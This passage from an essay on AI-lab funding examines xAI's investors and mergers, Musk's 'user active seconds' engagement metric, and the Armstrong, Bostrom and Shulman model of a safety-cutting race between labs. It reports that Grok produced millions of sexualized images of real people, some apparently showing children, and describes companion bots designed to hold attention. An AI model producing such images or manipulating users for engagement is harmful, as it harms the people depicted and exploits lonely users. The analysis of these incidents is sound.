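xAI took venture money, but its investors couldn't easily restrain its founder, Elon Musk. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia joined a $6bn round in May 2024 that valued xAI at $24bn. Earlier that month, xAI had given up its benefit corporation status, as CNBC later reported. No public evidence shows that investors asked for the change, though the timing might suggest they wanted it.

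In March 2025, xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in a deal that valued xAI at $80bn and X at $33bn. The chatbot Grok could then draw on X's posts and audience, and X's advertising business gave the combined company a direct interest in holding users' attention.

The clearest report of a time-spent target at a frontier lab is about xAI. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Musk had promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to Grok. According to the same report, the company's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

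Several of xAI's products fit this emphasis. In July 2025 it introduced Ani, an animated companion that flirted with users and wore more revealing clothes as they raised an affection score. In August it released an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting. xAI also released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and published one about six weeks later, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the company.

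Around the end of 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in several countries opened investigations.

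On 6 January 2026, during the scandal over the images, xAI announced that it had raised $20bn, $5bn more than it had sought. The round shows that the product's problems had done little to hurt xAI's ability to raise money. Most investors had presumably committed before the scandal, though, so their investment isn't evidence that they approved of the images.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI the next month. The deal valued SpaceX at $1tn and xAI at $250bn, and each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Former xAI shareholders therefore received about a fifth of the combined company. An investor from the May 2024 round had made at most 7.4 times their money, because the merger with X had already cut their stake by 29%:

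250 ÷ 24 × 80 ÷ 113 = 7.4

Other rounds diluted this further. Musk was on both sides of the deal, and xAI's investors received shares rather than cash, but SpaceX's listing a few months later let them sell without waiting for xAI to become profitable.

Reporting attributes "user active seconds" to Musk, so it would be hard to blame venture funds for it. Venture money helped pay for the products, as it did at Character.AI, but Zuckerberg reportedly pushed for more engaging companions without it. Both men have firm control of their companies, and both have social networks that earn money from attention.

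### A race that needs no investors

Competition between labs can explain hurried releases without any reference to who owns them. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). It works as follows:

1. Several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
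2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins.
3. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
4. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. The number e, which the model calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice when:

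s − Δ > s × (1 − e), or s > Δ ÷ e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ ÷ e or 1, whichever is lower. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams mind losing only half as much, the leader can choose 0.6, which reduces the chance to 40%. A smaller lead increases the chance of disaster.

Adding teams makes a close race more likely. If μ and e are both 1, the average lead is 1 ÷ (n + 1) for n teams, so the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is just behind can see that cutting safety could put it in front.

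This model doesn't include investors. It predicts that Google, OpenAI and a lab funded by a charity would all cut safety work if a rival were close behind, and that a lab with a long lead would take more care. The alarms at Google in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025 fit the first prediction, as does Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause in cases where a competitor has a comparable model.

Investors could still change the model's inputs. Venture funds helped to create Anthropic, SSI, Thinking Machines and xAI, which increased the number of teams, so a fund might make the race more dangerous even if it never hurried any of the labs it backed. On the other hand, an investor who owns shares in several rivals has less reason to mind which one wins. Sequoia has backed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and SSI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic and plans one in OpenAI. But an investor's view of rival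 labs affects the race only if the investor helps decide how much safety work a lab does, and these investors mostly lack the votes to do that.

SSI doesn't fit the model neatly. It promises to advance "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but it could do both only with a large lead, which it has never shown it has. Its secrecy should reduce the danger slightly by leaving rivals unsure how close it is, while public rankings like LM Arena would increase it by showing labs how close their rivals are.

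Some of the assumptions fit frontier labs poorly. The model has one race with one winner, while real labs release a new model every few months and several of them can prosper at once. Safety can also help a lab sell to businesses, and a government can slow all of them down. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it, then released it to the public on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

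The model also leaves out engagement. A race to build the most capable AI gives a lab no reason to keep lonely people chatting longer, unless their attention brings in money or data that helps the lab win. Thinking Machines and Meta face many of the same rivals and compete for the same researchers, but Meta, unlike Thinking Machines, has a large advertising business and has trained chatbots to message people first.
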